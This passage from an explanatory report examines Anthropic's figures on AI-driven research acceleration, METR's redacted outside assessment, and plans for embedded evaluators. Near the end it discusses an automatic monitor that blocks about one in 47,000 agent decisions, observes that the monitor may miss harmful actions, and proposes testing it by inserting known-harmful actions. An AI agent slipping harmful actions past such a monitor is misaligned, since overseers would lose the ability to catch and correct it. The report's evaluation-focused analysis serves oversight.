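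This supports the direction of Anthropic's three figures but doesn't confirm their size. A doubling in the pace of improvement is a different quantity from a rise in the share of work that Claude leads, and many other factors affect both. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but considers that number very uncertain.

The benchmark result also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across the alternatives METR tried, and 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR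 treated these estimates as very weak evidence. One person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company, because the work can get held up elsewhere.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The public therefore has a second opinion from people with less reason to favour Anthropic, but can't examine most of the evidence behind it.

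### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that they will come from several organisations and have access to processes, systems and data comparable to employees'. 凤凰网 adds that they will verify safety practices and keep monitoring the published measures. McCandlish describes METR's assessment as separate from this plan.

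OpenAI also published an update on automating its research in September 2026, but there is no common method for comparing it with Anthropic's index. Even if both companies used the same scale, each would probably use its own model as the grader, and the two models might assign the same work to different levels. Embedded evaluators could have a single model, or people, rate a sample from both companies.

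Anthropic's oversight figures raise a similar problem. In August 2026, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions made by the company's research and engineering agents. A low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions. Evaluators could check which by inserting actions they know to be harmful and counting how many the monitor blocks.

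For the coding figure, evaluators could draw random sessions from the start and end of the series, have engineers grade them without knowing the dates or Claude's verdicts, and publish Claude's grading error rates for each version. Publishing these rates would reveal nothing about how Anthropic trains its models, so confidentiality would be a poor reason to redact them.
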